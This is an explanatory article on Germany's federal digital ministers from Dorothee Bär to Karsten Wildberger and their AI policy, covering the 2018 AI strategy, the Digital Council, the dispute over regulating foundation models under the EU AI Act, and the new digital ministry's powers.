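# Germany's federal digital ministers and their AI policy, from Dorothee Bär to Karsten Wildberger (2018–2026)

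## What a German digital minister controls, and Dorothee Bär's post without a ministry (2018–2021)

Since 2018 three politicians have held Germany's top federal post for digital policy, each in a different role. As a minister of state in the Chancellery, the chancellor's office, Dorothee Bär was a junior member of the government and had no ministry. Volker Wissing ran a ministry that combined digital policy with transport. Karsten Wildberger heads the first federal ministry devoted to digital policy and the modernisation of the state.

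| Holder | Party | Post | In office | Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothee Bär | CSU | Minister of state for digitalisation, Chancellery | 14 March 2018 – 8 December 2021 | Angela Merkel (CDU) |
| Volker Wissing | FDP; no party from November 2024 | Minister for Digital and Transport (BMDV) | December 2021 – May 2025 | Olaf Scholz (SPD) |
| Karsten Wildberger | CDU | Minister for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) | since May 2025 | Friedrich Merz (CDU) |

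A digital minister's influence depends on how the German government divides its work. Under the constitution, the chancellor sets general policy, but each minister runs their own field independently. One ministry normally has lead responsibility (Federführung) for a bill or a European negotiation. It has the right and duty to draft the text or negotiate on the government's behalf, in consultation with the other ministries. Those ministries can object, and the cabinet settles disputes that officials cannot, but the lead ministry's officials know the file best. A digital minister without lead responsibility for a law has to work on another ministry's draft.

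For AI, the most important such text is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices outright and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm safety or rights, as in hiring or medical devices. Chatbots and AI-generated images are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and most other AI software has hardly any duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that serve many tasks. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission enforces that chapter, while the member states enforce most of the rest through market surveillance authorities, national bodies that check AI systems and can impose penalties. Wissing's dispute over foundation models took place during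 the negotiation of the Act, and Wildberger's work concerns its enforcement. Bär had little chance to work on either, since the Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021, less than eight months before she left office.

### The AI strategy of 2018

Bär's post gave her a coordinating role without lead responsibility. She could call ministries together, collect their plans in one document, press them about delays and speak for the government in public. She could not draft a bill on her own authority, negotiate it in Brussels or spend a programme's budget. The national AI strategy of November 2018 is the obvious test of her influence, because the cabinet adopted it eight months into her term and committed about €3 billion to it. If the coordinator mattered much for AI, there should be evidence of her role in the strategy's drafting, funding or public defence.

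The ministries for economics, research and labour led the drafting of the strategy, according to the federal government's reply to a question from Left party MPs (Bundesregierung, 2018). They were responsible for its content and for how the other ministries took part under the government's joint rules of procedure. The government collected outside views through an online consultation and six expert forums. The Chancellery was involved through a cabinet committee on digitalisation, which discussed the strategy at its first meeting on 27 June 2018 and was supposed to follow its progress. Such a committee can catch conflicts between ministries, but it does so late, once there is a text to disagree about.

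The federal government's announcement, *AI – a brand for Germany*, lists three goals: to make Germany and Europe leaders in developing and applying AI, to ensure that AI is developed responsibly and for the common good, and to anchor AI in society through public dialogue and active political steering. The government derived twelve fields of action from these goals. Most of the €3 billion, spread over the years to 2025, was meant for research, and the government hoped that companies would match it. The announcement quotes Merkel and the economics minister, Peter Altmaier, but not Bär.

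The AI budget was also divided by ministry. Replying to the Greens in February 2019, the Bundesregierung (2019) listed the lead ministries' AI funds for that year: €61.5 million at research, €29.9 million at economics and €0.84 million at labour. It could not yet divide the €3 billion among years or programmes. A further €50 million for 2019 sat in the general budget, blocked until the ministries agreed on a joint plan. This might have given a coordinator some leverage, since the money could not be spent without an agreement. But the government described that agreement as a matter for the ministries concerned, and gave the Chancellery only a "special role" in coordinating digital measures generally.

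In parliament, too, others led on the AI strategy. The research minister, Anja Karliczek, opened the Bundestag's debate on it on 15 February 2019 and promised 100 new AI professorships. The minutes, *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019), list sixteen speakers, and Bär was not one of them. The proposal for the committee stage put the research committee in the lead, with the committee on the digital agenda as one of eleven others. The research ministry also signed both of the government's written answers on the strategy, whereas the Chancellery signed answers about its own bodies and documents.

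One of those documents was the Bundesregierung's *Digitalisierung gestalten* (2018), the implementation strategy for all digital policy, which included the AI strategy. The Chancellery sent the document to the Bundestag on 15 November 2018, and Bär presented it there the week after the AI debate. *Der digitale Ruck* (2019), an article in the Bundestag's weekly newspaper Das Parlament, reported that it had 154 pages and 111 measures in five fields, from school broadband to online applications for child benefit. The measures were the ministries' own projects.

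MPs disagreed about what this was worth. Nadine Schön (CDU) argued that a government had for the first time set out all its digital measures openly, with goals and steps. Frank Sitta (FDP) called it a jumble without priorities that listed AI next to the smart refrigerator. Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) criticised the lack of start and end dates, costs and results. She also argued that the measures had obviously not been coordinated, because otherwise the ministries would have pooled their work on digital skills in rural areas. Her complaint is more damaging to Bär's office than Sitta's, since the office existed to coordinate. Schön also had a point, because an inventory makes it harder for ministries to hide delays, and a post without a budget can produce one. But an inventory does not give anyone the power to drop low-priority measures.

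Bär also co-chaired an advisory circle called the Innovation Council. It is hard to connect the council with the AI strategy, because the government's accounts of whom it consulted mention associations, institutions and experts, but not the council. A November 2018 overview by the Bundestag's research service, *Organisationseinheiten zu Digitalisierung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018), does not list it among the Chancellery's bodies either, although the service warned that the overview might be incomplete.

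Bär may still have had informal influence, since a minister of state who works near the chancellor can telephone colleagues without the calls appearing in parliamentary papers. She hinted at how difficult the work was in August 2018, when she told the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that expert advisers would help Merkel overcome "resistance in a government". AfD MPs asked which resistance she meant, and the Chancellery replied only that outside expertise can produce criticism as well as support and that both are useful.

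### What Bär said about AI

Her record on AI itself is thin. The subject came up most directly in an interview with Harald Welzer and Peter Unfried for the magazine FUTURZWEI, which taz, a Berlin daily, listed on 16 December 2018. They asked how she saw artificial intelligence, and also discussed fears, conservatism and her children's digital upbringing. The headline repeated a joke about air taxis. Bär had brought these up on television in March 2018, in a conversation about Germany's slow internet, and people continued to mock her for it after she took office.

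Bär spoke about skills in the Bundestag in February 2019. Das Parlament quotes her as asking for a "digital canon", including programming, data analysis, robotics and digital ethics, alongside the classic school subjects. She added that digitalisation is more than technology and called for a "digital jolt" through the country. Her proposal concerned education, which in Germany is mainly the responsibility of the federal states.

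Bär was more specific about data protection in *Surfing safely in the digital world* (Lüber, 2018), an interview for the website deutschland.de on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. She defended the regulation, above all because it lets people see how their data is used and have it erased. Asked about her much-quoted remark that German data protection dated from the 18th century, she explained that she was criticising its fragmentation, not the principle. Germany was then a patchwork of small realms, and the data protection authorities of today's federal states still judged the same practice differently. "That's lethal as far as innovation is concerned," she said. She thought that Germany had missed its chance in consumer technology but was still well placed in industry and mobility, and that data protection hardly mattered for uses such as predictive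 maintenance, where software foresees faults in machines.

These statements suggest that Bär worried more about fragmented rules and missing skills than about too little regulation, but they do not amount to a position on how the state should regulate AI. The interview also shows the limits of her post, because when discussing companies that felt overburdened by the new rules, she pointed to the information work of "the responsible Ministry of the Interior". Since May 2025 she has been federal minister for research, technology and space. A year into that job, she asked for more attention to AI's opportunities instead of only its risks, according to osna.fm's *German Minister Acknowledges Papal AI Encyclical, Calls for Balanced Focus on Opportunities* (2026).

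### The Digital Council

The outside advisers Bär had in mind were the Digital Council (Digitalrat). The 2018 coalition agreement had promised such a body in a single sentence. The council first met on 22 August 2018, with ten members under Katrin Suder, a former state secretary in the defence ministry. The Chancellery picked them as individuals from research, start-ups and established business. It did not let unions, parties or trade associations send delegates, which some of those organisations resented. One member left early on, and nine remained.

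Merkel had called the council powerful. In September 2018 the AfD asked what budget and powers justified that description. The Bundesregierung (2018) answered that the council had neither and did not need them, because its value lay in its members' experience.

Most of what is known about how the Digital Council worked internally comes from *German Digital Council*, a 2021 case study by Budish, Gasser and Eigen from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The study draws on interviews with council members and Chancellery officials who worked closely with them. The bylaws made meetings and papers confidential by default and provided for at least two meetings a year with the chancellor and key ministers. The council preferred workshops and direct work on projects, and decided against white papers and written recommendations. Its chair dealt with the head of Department 6, the Chancellery's digital policy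 department, so even this link between experts and government did not formally run through Bär.

Little is therefore known about what the council advised on AI. The government had told the Left party's MPs that the council's task included the AI strategy and that it could comment on its own initiative or on request. Merkel had named AI as one of four themes for it, beside broadband, school funding and an online portal for citizens. In an interview with *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day of the first meeting, Suder instead listed social change, work, the handling of data, start-ups and new forms of participation. The six focus areas in the bylaws resemble her list more than Merkel's, and AI is not one of them. The bylaws also excluded research, because other bodies already dealt with it. Research was to get most of the AI strategy's money, so the largest part of the strategy was outside the council's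 formal remit. The council may still have discussed AI under headings such as work or data, but no change to the strategy's text can be traced to it.

The council's other work had clearer results. It argued early that Germany should make better use of data, particularly data that do not concern individuals, and the Chancellery was then asked to draft a national data strategy. Members advised on the key points of December 2019 and on many versions of the final text, which the government adopted in January 2021. The council also worked on modernising public registers. German authorities keep civil-status, residence and land records in separate registers, so citizens have to submit the same papers repeatedly. Earlier attempts to connect the registers had failed over data protection. According to the case study, members held well over 200 conversations with ministries and politicians of both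 governing parties. These conversations helped to set up a high-level group, which worked out an architecture and a law with the tax number as common identifier. Both chambers of parliament passed the law. The council also trained senior officials, including state secretaries, in agile working methods, and helped to open a fellowship programme in digital skills to federal civil servants.

Budish and colleagues conclude that the council had a significant impact. There are good reasons to discount this somewhat, since Gasser was a member, the council had informally invited the study (without paying for it), and the interviews left out the ministries that received the council's advice. The three researchers disclose all of this and write that an impartial assessment would have to start with people outside the council. The register law is the strongest item on the list because anyone can check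 that it exists. Only the other participants could say whether it would have passed without those 200 conversations. The changes of mindset that members report are harder still to verify, and the members gave up on measurable targets because they found none that fitted.

According to the same interviews, ministers made promises in council meetings and then did not pass them on to their own officials. The council had no staff to follow up, so it tracked projects on a slide in red, yellow and green and relied on the ministries to report their own progress, sometimes inaccurately. Its meetings came straight after cabinet, when ministers were still busy with the crisis of the day. Secrecy helped the council win the trust of sceptical ministries, but it also meant the council could not apply pressure as other commissions do, by publishing a report and going on television.

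Merkel's personal interest did not make up for this. One official told the researchers that German ministries are more independent of the Chancellery than American agencies are of the White House, so her support gave the council no authority inside them. Bär's post very likely faced the same obstacle, since the council's nine experts met it despite regular access to the chancellor and key ministers.

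### The first dispute over a digital ministry

In 2018 the AfD asked why the government was not creating a digital ministry. The Chancellery answered that digital policy cuts across all fields and cannot sensibly be separated from the subjects of the individual ministries. Introducing AI in hospitals, for example, requires people who understand hospitals. A few months later, the Greens asked whether Germany should follow Britain and build a new structure for its AI policy. The government made the same argument, replying that many ministries had something to contribute, so coordination among them was appropriate and no new structure was necessary.

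According to the research service's overview, thirteen ministries besides the Chancellery had their own units, advisory boards or projects for digitalisation or AI. The foreign office had two task forces and a special envoy. The labour ministry had founded a think tank on digital work, which also handled the ministry's share of the AI strategy, and the agriculture ministry had put digital officers into every department. One can read the overview as proof that digital policy is part of all government work, or as a sign that none of the thirteen ministries was responsible for digital policy as a whole.

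The opposition took the second view. In a Bundestag motion (November 2018), the FDP praised France for the clarity that came from giving one person the main responsibility for AI. It contrasted this with the German government, which it said prided itself on its new commissions. Joana Cotar of the AfD said that making digital policy a matter for the boss should look different from Bär's position in the Chancellery. She wanted a ministry with its own budget to coordinate digital policy.

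The government was right that no ministry could take over every digital question without absorbing much of the work of other ministries. But environmental policy also touches farming, transport and industry, and Germany has had an environment ministry since 1986. A digital minister could likewise lead on some laws and budgets, provided they were chosen carefully. Supporters of a ministry tended to overlook the difficulty that the Digital Council ran into. A digital minister can lead only on the policy areas that other ministries give up, and on everything else is consulted like any other minister.

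Merkel's government kept to its position until it left office. The next coalition abolished Bär's post in December 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *Dorothee Bär*, and added digital policy to the transport ministry. Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, criticized this arrangement in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Ein Ministerium für Digitales, Innovation und Neue Medien* (2025), a press release issued in the weeks after the federal election. He said digital change must no longer be "managed by the transport minister in his lunch break". He wanted a federal ministry for digital administration and infrastructure, innovation, the digital economy and start-ups, and the fight against disinformation, but did not list AI separately.

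## Volker Wissing and the proposal to let foundation-model developers regulate themselves

The ministry that Mehring mocked, Volker Wissing's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV), was responsible for railways, roads, broadband, mobile networks and the government's digital strategy. For AI, it set up Mission KI, a programme meant to connect data from different sectors, prepare funding for new applications and develop tests for a voluntary quality seal. But Wissing did not have lead responsibility for the AI Act.

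### Who negotiated for Germany

Chancellor Olaf Scholz had given that responsibility jointly to the economics ministry, which the Greens held, and the justice ministry, which belonged to Wissing's own party, the FDP. The two ministries still shared it after the Act came into force, according to the Bundesregierung's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), a reply to CDU/CSU MPs. The BMDV's job was to present the government's agreed position in the Telecommunications Council, where EU ministers discussed the Act. Press reports sometimes confused these roles. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), for example, described the economics and digital ministries as jointly in charge.

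The real division showed in the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023. The minutes, *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), record that the economics and justice ministries reported on the AI Act, and that Wissing came in afterwards to talk about his own ministry's projects. Reinhard Brandl (CDU/CSU) told him that he liked his position on the Act but doubted that it had entered the negotiations at all. Wissing called this a particularly unsuitable example and said he had personally proposed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI to the G7 digital ministers, partly to prepare the talks on the Act.

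He had a point, because the paper Germany wrote with France and Italy in November 2023 refers to the G7 principles. But it was not Wissing's paper. Franziska Brantner, parliamentary state secretary in the economics ministry, told the committee that it originated at a meeting of the three countries' economics ministers in Rome. The justice ministry's representative added that the whole German government had agreed on the text.

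Wissing had never opposed an AI law as such. In April 2023 he said in *WISSING-Interview* (Block and Uhlenbroich, 2023) that Europe had to regulate AI sensibly "before it is too late" and must not take years to do it again. He wanted a legal framework for the use of AI that would protect democracy, transparency and neutrality. He also rejected Italy's action against ChatGPT, arguing that if all of Europe copied it, people would be left with American and Chinese systems. In the committee he said he wanted to regulate applications and, as far as possible, leave the technology alone, because nobody could foresee the effects of rules for a technology that changes so quickly, and ill-suited rules might drive development abroad.

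### How the negotiations broke down

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for all of them, whatever their use. By late October the negotiators from Parliament, the Commission and the Council of member states were moving towards a compromise called the tiered approach. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes the draft that Spain, then chairing the Council, presented on 5 November. Under this draft, every developer would have to document its model's performance and limits and prove that it respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

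This compromise collapsed on 10 November. In a Council working party, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would then have given the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%".

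The three governments circulated their counter-proposal on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Wissing told Reuters that he was very pleased and that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Euractiv (2023) quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called the paper "a declaration of war". The Commission tried to mediate the next day with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties.

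### What mandatory self-regulation meant

Italy, France and Germany's two-page counter-proposal, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), accepts rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. For the underlying models, it proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available, the only part that the three governments called mandatory. The card would explain how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. It could include the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

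An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority was to publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. They could follow only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct reported violations. Even then, the EU would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a sanction system.

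The governments did not say how long the observation period would last, and they required only "some level of transparency and security" in the cards. It is also unclear what would have made the cards mandatory. The paper cites Article 69 of the draft Act as a model, but that article concerned voluntary codes. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a longer version of the Reuters report, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on those who signed up. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), an opinion piece from a digital policy think tank, called the term an oxymoron. That goes too far, since a law can require a disclosure and let industry decide on its form, but the three governments did not draft such a requirement.

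### Three premises and their critics

The case for the proposal rests on the premises that the risk lies in the application rather than the model, that statutory duties would hold back European developers, and that the EU can tighten codes later if they fail.

The claim about applications had wide support in industry. Fifteen associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, also wanted rules only for high-risk uses. The claim is plausible in many cases, since the same language model can write birthday cards or sort job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. The best objection is that a fault in a model spreads to every product built on it, and the firms that build those products can't see or repair it. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal would shift the costs of compliance and liability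 from a few developers to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Germany's data protection authorities also called for rules for the models themselves.

Supporters could reply that model cards would give those firms the information they need. But even the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, including model developers, and agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for developers. It rejected the tiers, but warned that without sufficient documentation, firms using a model for high-risk purposes, often small ones, would face a liability risk they could not manage. The three governments also undermined their own premise when they asked for codes that protect foundation models against abuse, since how easily a model can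 be abused depends at least partly on the model itself.

The argument about competition came largely from the companies concerned. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals with far more money and computing power. Kohn and van Neerven report that the governments changed course under pressure from such companies, as does Verfassungsblog. The companies' involvement is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make their argument wrong. A fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small developer than on Google. The German AI Association was also worried about trade secrets.

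The strictest duties in the tiered approach, however, would have applied to the most powerful models, most of which came from outside Europe. Dropping those duties would have relieved OpenAI and Google at least as much as Aleph Alpha. A European developer could fairly object that it hoped to build such models itself one day and would then face the same duties, but the joint paper does not estimate those future costs. The governments did not ask for an exemption for small providers either. According to Euronews, they feared that customers would trust European models less if only the large American providers had to follow the code.

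The governments' strongest argument for starting with codes that could be tightened later was that in 2023 there was little experience with testing foundation models, and a legislator who writes "un-tested norms" into a regulation cannot easily correct them. Critics doubted that the codes would ever be tightened. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that without rules for foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". Open Future pointed to social networks, which the EU had regulated only after they had become dominant.

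The conditions for sanctions support the critics' case. Somebody would have to notice and report repeated breaches, and the developer would have to fail to respond. The EU would then need an impact assessment and presumably a new law. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The wish for flexibility was reasonable, but a statute can also provide it, for example by letting the Commission change technical thresholds without a new law.

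### Standards bodies, the December agreement and Germany's yes

According to Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023), Wissing put forward a variant in late November in which standards bodies would regulate AI models, and Germany planned a second paper to spell out its "regulated self-regulation". Such bodies bring together companies, consumer groups and other experts and decide by consensus, which would have answered the complaint that developers were writing their own rules. But in EU product law, a harmonised standard spells out a legal requirement, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet that requirement. Without a legal duty for models, following a standard would have created no such presumption. The standards bodies were also busy with the Commission's first request, made in May 2023, which concerned high-risk systems, according to the German government page *AI standardisation*.

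On 8 December, the negotiators reached a provisional agreement that bound model developers by law and kept the two tiers the joint paper had expressly opposed. Brantner nevertheless told the Bundestag committee five days later that the paper had made a very noticeable difference. She argued that Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the Act altogether and had only wanted codes for the smaller ones, but the joint paper does not distinguish between smaller and larger models. Her case was stronger on the codes of practice, which the Act uses to spell out its duties.

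Wissing still held back, telling the committee that he could not judge the result without the written text, and in January Berlin and Paris wanted to return to the rules for general-purpose AI, according to Mangin in *Artificial intelligence*. On 26 January the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) criticised parts of the Act but warned that its failure might cause greater collateral damage, with months of uncertainty for companies that wanted to use AI.

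On 30 January Wissing gave up his opposition. The two lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported. The member states' ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," Wissing said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). He also claimed improvements for small and medium-sized firms but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU*, describes him as isolated in the coalition. He had been able to delay Germany's decision because the ministries needed a common position, but there is no sign that the delay changed the rules for models.

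### A start-up under four sets of rules

Suppose a European start-up offers a language model that it trained with 3×10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (units of text) and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 12.5 trillion tokens would reach this figure.

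| Text | Does the computing power matter? | What the start-up discloses | What it does about risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | No | Technical documentation, instructions for firms using the model, a summary of copyrighted training data, an entry in an EU database | Identifies and reduces foreseeable risks, tests the model |
| Spanish tiered draft, November 2023 | Perhaps: the Commission was to define the "most powerful" models within 18 months | Documentation of performance and limits, proof of copyright compliance | If its model counts as "most powerful": registration, risk assessment, audits |
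| Three-country paper, November 2023 | No | A model card | Follows a code of conduct and reports test results on the card |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | Yes: above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk | Technical documentation, information for firms using the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Evaluates and attacks its own model in tests, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents, secures the model against theft and attack |

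Under the final Act, the start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, but the Commission decides. If it breaks the rules, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the three-country paper, a start-up that published a poor model card would at first have risked only bad publicity.

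The example also shows a weakness of the threshold. The start-up may have 50 employees, but it has the same additional duties as Google because the threshold applies to the model, regardless of the company's size. A rival with an equally capable model trained with only 9×10^24 operations would normally have just the basic duties. The German AI Association had criticised such thresholds as impractical and inflexible for similar reasons. The Act reduces the problem somewhat by letting the Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it, using criteria such as the number of users.

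### What survived in the code of practice

Parts of the three-country paper reappeared in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting developers, researchers and civil society. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, similar to a model card but more detailed. A second chapter covers copyright, and a third, on safety and security, is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk.

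Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The 2025 code helps companies fulfil statutory duties that the code proposed in the three-country paper would have replaced.

The AI Act also has a counterpart to the proposed observation period. The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers had a year without fines, and they knew from the start when it would end. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

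### The banking crisis as a warning

In 2024, after the EU had passed the Act, Wissing told Steiner in *Volker Wissing*, an interview for the computer magazine c't, that the state must not hinder the development of AI, because creative people would otherwise look elsewhere. He said developers needed freedom to experiment. He then brought up the banking crisis himself, recalling that people had expected competition to make the banks regulate themselves, but the resulting system forced nobody to take responsibility. Almost everything had top credit ratings, he said, and supervision had grown far more slowly than the markets. Asked whether he feared the same with AI, he said no, but added that the state had to learn from that time. It had to understand the technology, have oversight and set up a certification system. He already had the Bundesnetzagentur in mind as supervisor.

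One can reconcile the two halves of the interview, because a state can let developers build what they like and still insist on knowing what they are building, just as a bank supervisor inspects a bank's books without choosing its borrowers. Wissing added that this time the state would use the technology itself. That should help it understand AI, but using a chatbot doesn't give the state access to the developer's test results.

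The banking comparison is much harder to reconcile with the proposal Wissing had welcomed in November 2023. A model card is the developer's own assessment of its product, and the paper said only that a public body "could" check it. If misleading credit ratings contributed to the banking crisis, unchecked model cards are a poor safeguard for AI. Wissing's complaint that supervision came too slowly also counts against a plan that postponed sanctions indefinitely. The final Act lets the Commission demand documents and test models, so it fits his lesson from the banking crisis better than the text he had preferred.

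When Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, Wissing left the FDP but stayed in office. He also took over the justice ministry, which gave him a share of the lead responsibility for the AI Act that he had lacked during the negotiations.

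## Karsten Wildberger's ministry and his views on AI, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Wissing handed over his digital duties to Karsten Wildberger, a retail executive who belonged to no party. The new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had just created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS). It became the lead ministry for implementing the AI Act in Germany, a role Wissing's digital ministry never had.

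### How Merz assembled the ministry

A German chancellor can move tasks between ministries by decree, without a vote in parliament. Merz did so on 6 May 2025, the day he took office. The *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) transferred tasks to the BMDS from the Chancellery and five ministries.

| Previously responsible | Assigned to the BMDS | Stayed or went elsewhere |
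|---|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy, strategic foresight | – |
| Interior | Online public services, federal IT and networks, cybersecurity of the federal administration, general IT purchasing | Passports and identity cards |
| Transport | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure | Satellite navigation and communication (to research) |
| Economics | Digital economy, law on data use, digital sovereignty, cutting bureaucracy, the annual Digital Summit | AI gigafactories, the innovation agency SPRIND, development of digital technologies (to research) |
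| Finance | Federal IT service centre (ITZBund), sovereign cloud | The centre's work for the tax authorities |
| Justice | Lead on implementing the AI Act, secretariat for better regulation | Consumer protection online |

Merz also gave the BMDS a veto over all major IT spending by the federal administration. The veto does not cover the defence ministry, police and security work, the foreign intelligence service or the tax administration. Neither Bär nor Wissing had such power over other ministries' budgets.

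Much of this had not been put into practice at first. In July 2025 the Greens asked which units, posts and funds the new ministry had received. They argued that shared lead responsibility had repeatedly forced Germany to abstain in Brussels, and asked whether the new ministry would end this. The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (2025) that it could give no figures yet because the BMDS was still negotiating with the ministries that had to give up resources.

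Wildberger lost one of these negotiations, over the federal IT service centre. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil (SPD), set limits from the start on what he would concede, and his ministry kept the centre. heise online's *Missing Link*, a review of the digital ministry's first year, calls the dispute a crash course in political power and adds that Wildberger would not describe the outcome as a defeat. Wildberger is in charge of federal IT and can block other ministries' IT purchases, but he does not control the agency that runs many federal systems.

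The research ministry is the other important limit on Wildberger's authority over AI. Under Dorothee Bär, it is responsible for the gigafactories (very large data centres for training AI models) and for SPRIND, which funds breakthrough inventions. Wildberger can speak about both, but Bär's ministry has the lead.

### A manager in government

Wildberger trained as a physicist, worked for many years as a manager in telecommunications and for a time at the energy company E.ON, and then ran Ceconomy, which owns the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. He had never held political office before becoming minister, and joined the CDU only afterwards.

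Wildberger runs the BMDS much like a company. heise online reports that he sets deadlines, product features and performance indicators himself, and that he skips the usual reporting chain and talks directly to the official in charge. The ministry's May 2026 organisation chart includes a staff unit for targets, impact and "missions" (BMDS, 2026). Shortly before his first anniversary in office he dismissed his state secretary, which people inside the ministry took as a warning. In the Financial Times article *Germany's new deregulation chief vows to be more subtle than Elon Musk*, however, he distanced himself from Musk's mass dismissals in Washington and said a professional toolkit holds more than a chainsaw.

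### AI as a motor of growth and state reform

In his first budget speech (Bundesregierung, 2025), Wildberger called AI the key to future growth and said that both the economy and the state had to use it. His central idea is that the same technology should raise output in companies and repair a slow administration. In February 2026 he told Min, in *Germany is embracing AI 'at full speed' as digital transformation is 'critical'*, that AI would let Germany "leapfrog" stages of digitalisation it had missed. The BMDS website quotes him as saying that AI will bring growth only to those who build it as well as buy it.

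The idea is that public authorities should use AI, the state should become an early large customer, Germany should have more computing capacity, and Europe should master the key technologies itself. Progress on one of these goals can leave the others unmet. For example, an authority that uses an American model to process applications faster has modernised itself but has done nothing for European developers.

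Wildberger has given the most concrete figure for AI in public administration. In his one-year review of May 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026), he said the government was using AI to check permit applications, and that this cut the effort for complex infrastructure permits by more than 80%. He did not define "effort". If the figure covers only document checking, and checking makes up, say, 30% of the work on a permit, the total saving would be about 24%. The wider framework is the Bundesregierung's *Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), which the cabinet adopted on 1 October 2025.

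According to heise online, Wildberger would rather first use AI to make services easier to use than wait for slow projects such as connecting the public registers. That way, citizens notice a change before the next election. But an AI assistant cannot fetch a birth certificate from a register it has no access to, so the slow projects remain necessary. Some of the progress has also come from digitalisation that does not depend on AI. In his speech on the 2027 budget (Bundesregierung), Wildberger reported that more than 60 million people could register a change of address online. He also promoted the Deutschland-Stack, a common technical basis for federal, state and local authorities that includes shared standards and a sovereign cloud. No separate budget for AI in the administration is known, and in spring 2026 Merz and Klingbeil asked him to find another €3 billion in savings.

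As an anchor customer, the state would buy AI models itself and so give suppliers reliable demand. In *Federal Digital Minister*, a September 2025 interview with heise online, Wildberger said he wanted to make digital sovereignty a criterion in public contracts and to compare the total cost of ownership instead of the purchase price. For example, a system that costs €10 million plus €3 million a year in licence fees has a lower purchase price than one that costs €16 million plus €1 million a year, but over five years it costs €25 million, compared with €21 million for the other.

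Wildberger has named neither a sum nor a share of contracts for European suppliers. Representatives of Germany, France, Mistral and the software company SAP signed a letter of intent in Berlin in November 2025, but a year later his ministry, the BMDS, had to deny that it had withdrawn from the project, as dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026) reports.

The targets for computing capacity are clearer. The data centre strategy, which the cabinet adopted on 18 March 2026, calls for Germany to at least double the capacity of its data centres and quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing by 2030. Wildberger repeated these targets at the Digital Summit in November, but at its opening he announced no new funding and no timetable for individual sites. A fourfold increase requires growth of about a third every year, counted from the cabinet's decision to the end of 2030. The strategy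 contains 28 measures for faster grid connections, faster permits and more sovereign cloud and AI capacity, all of which are to start by about March 2027.

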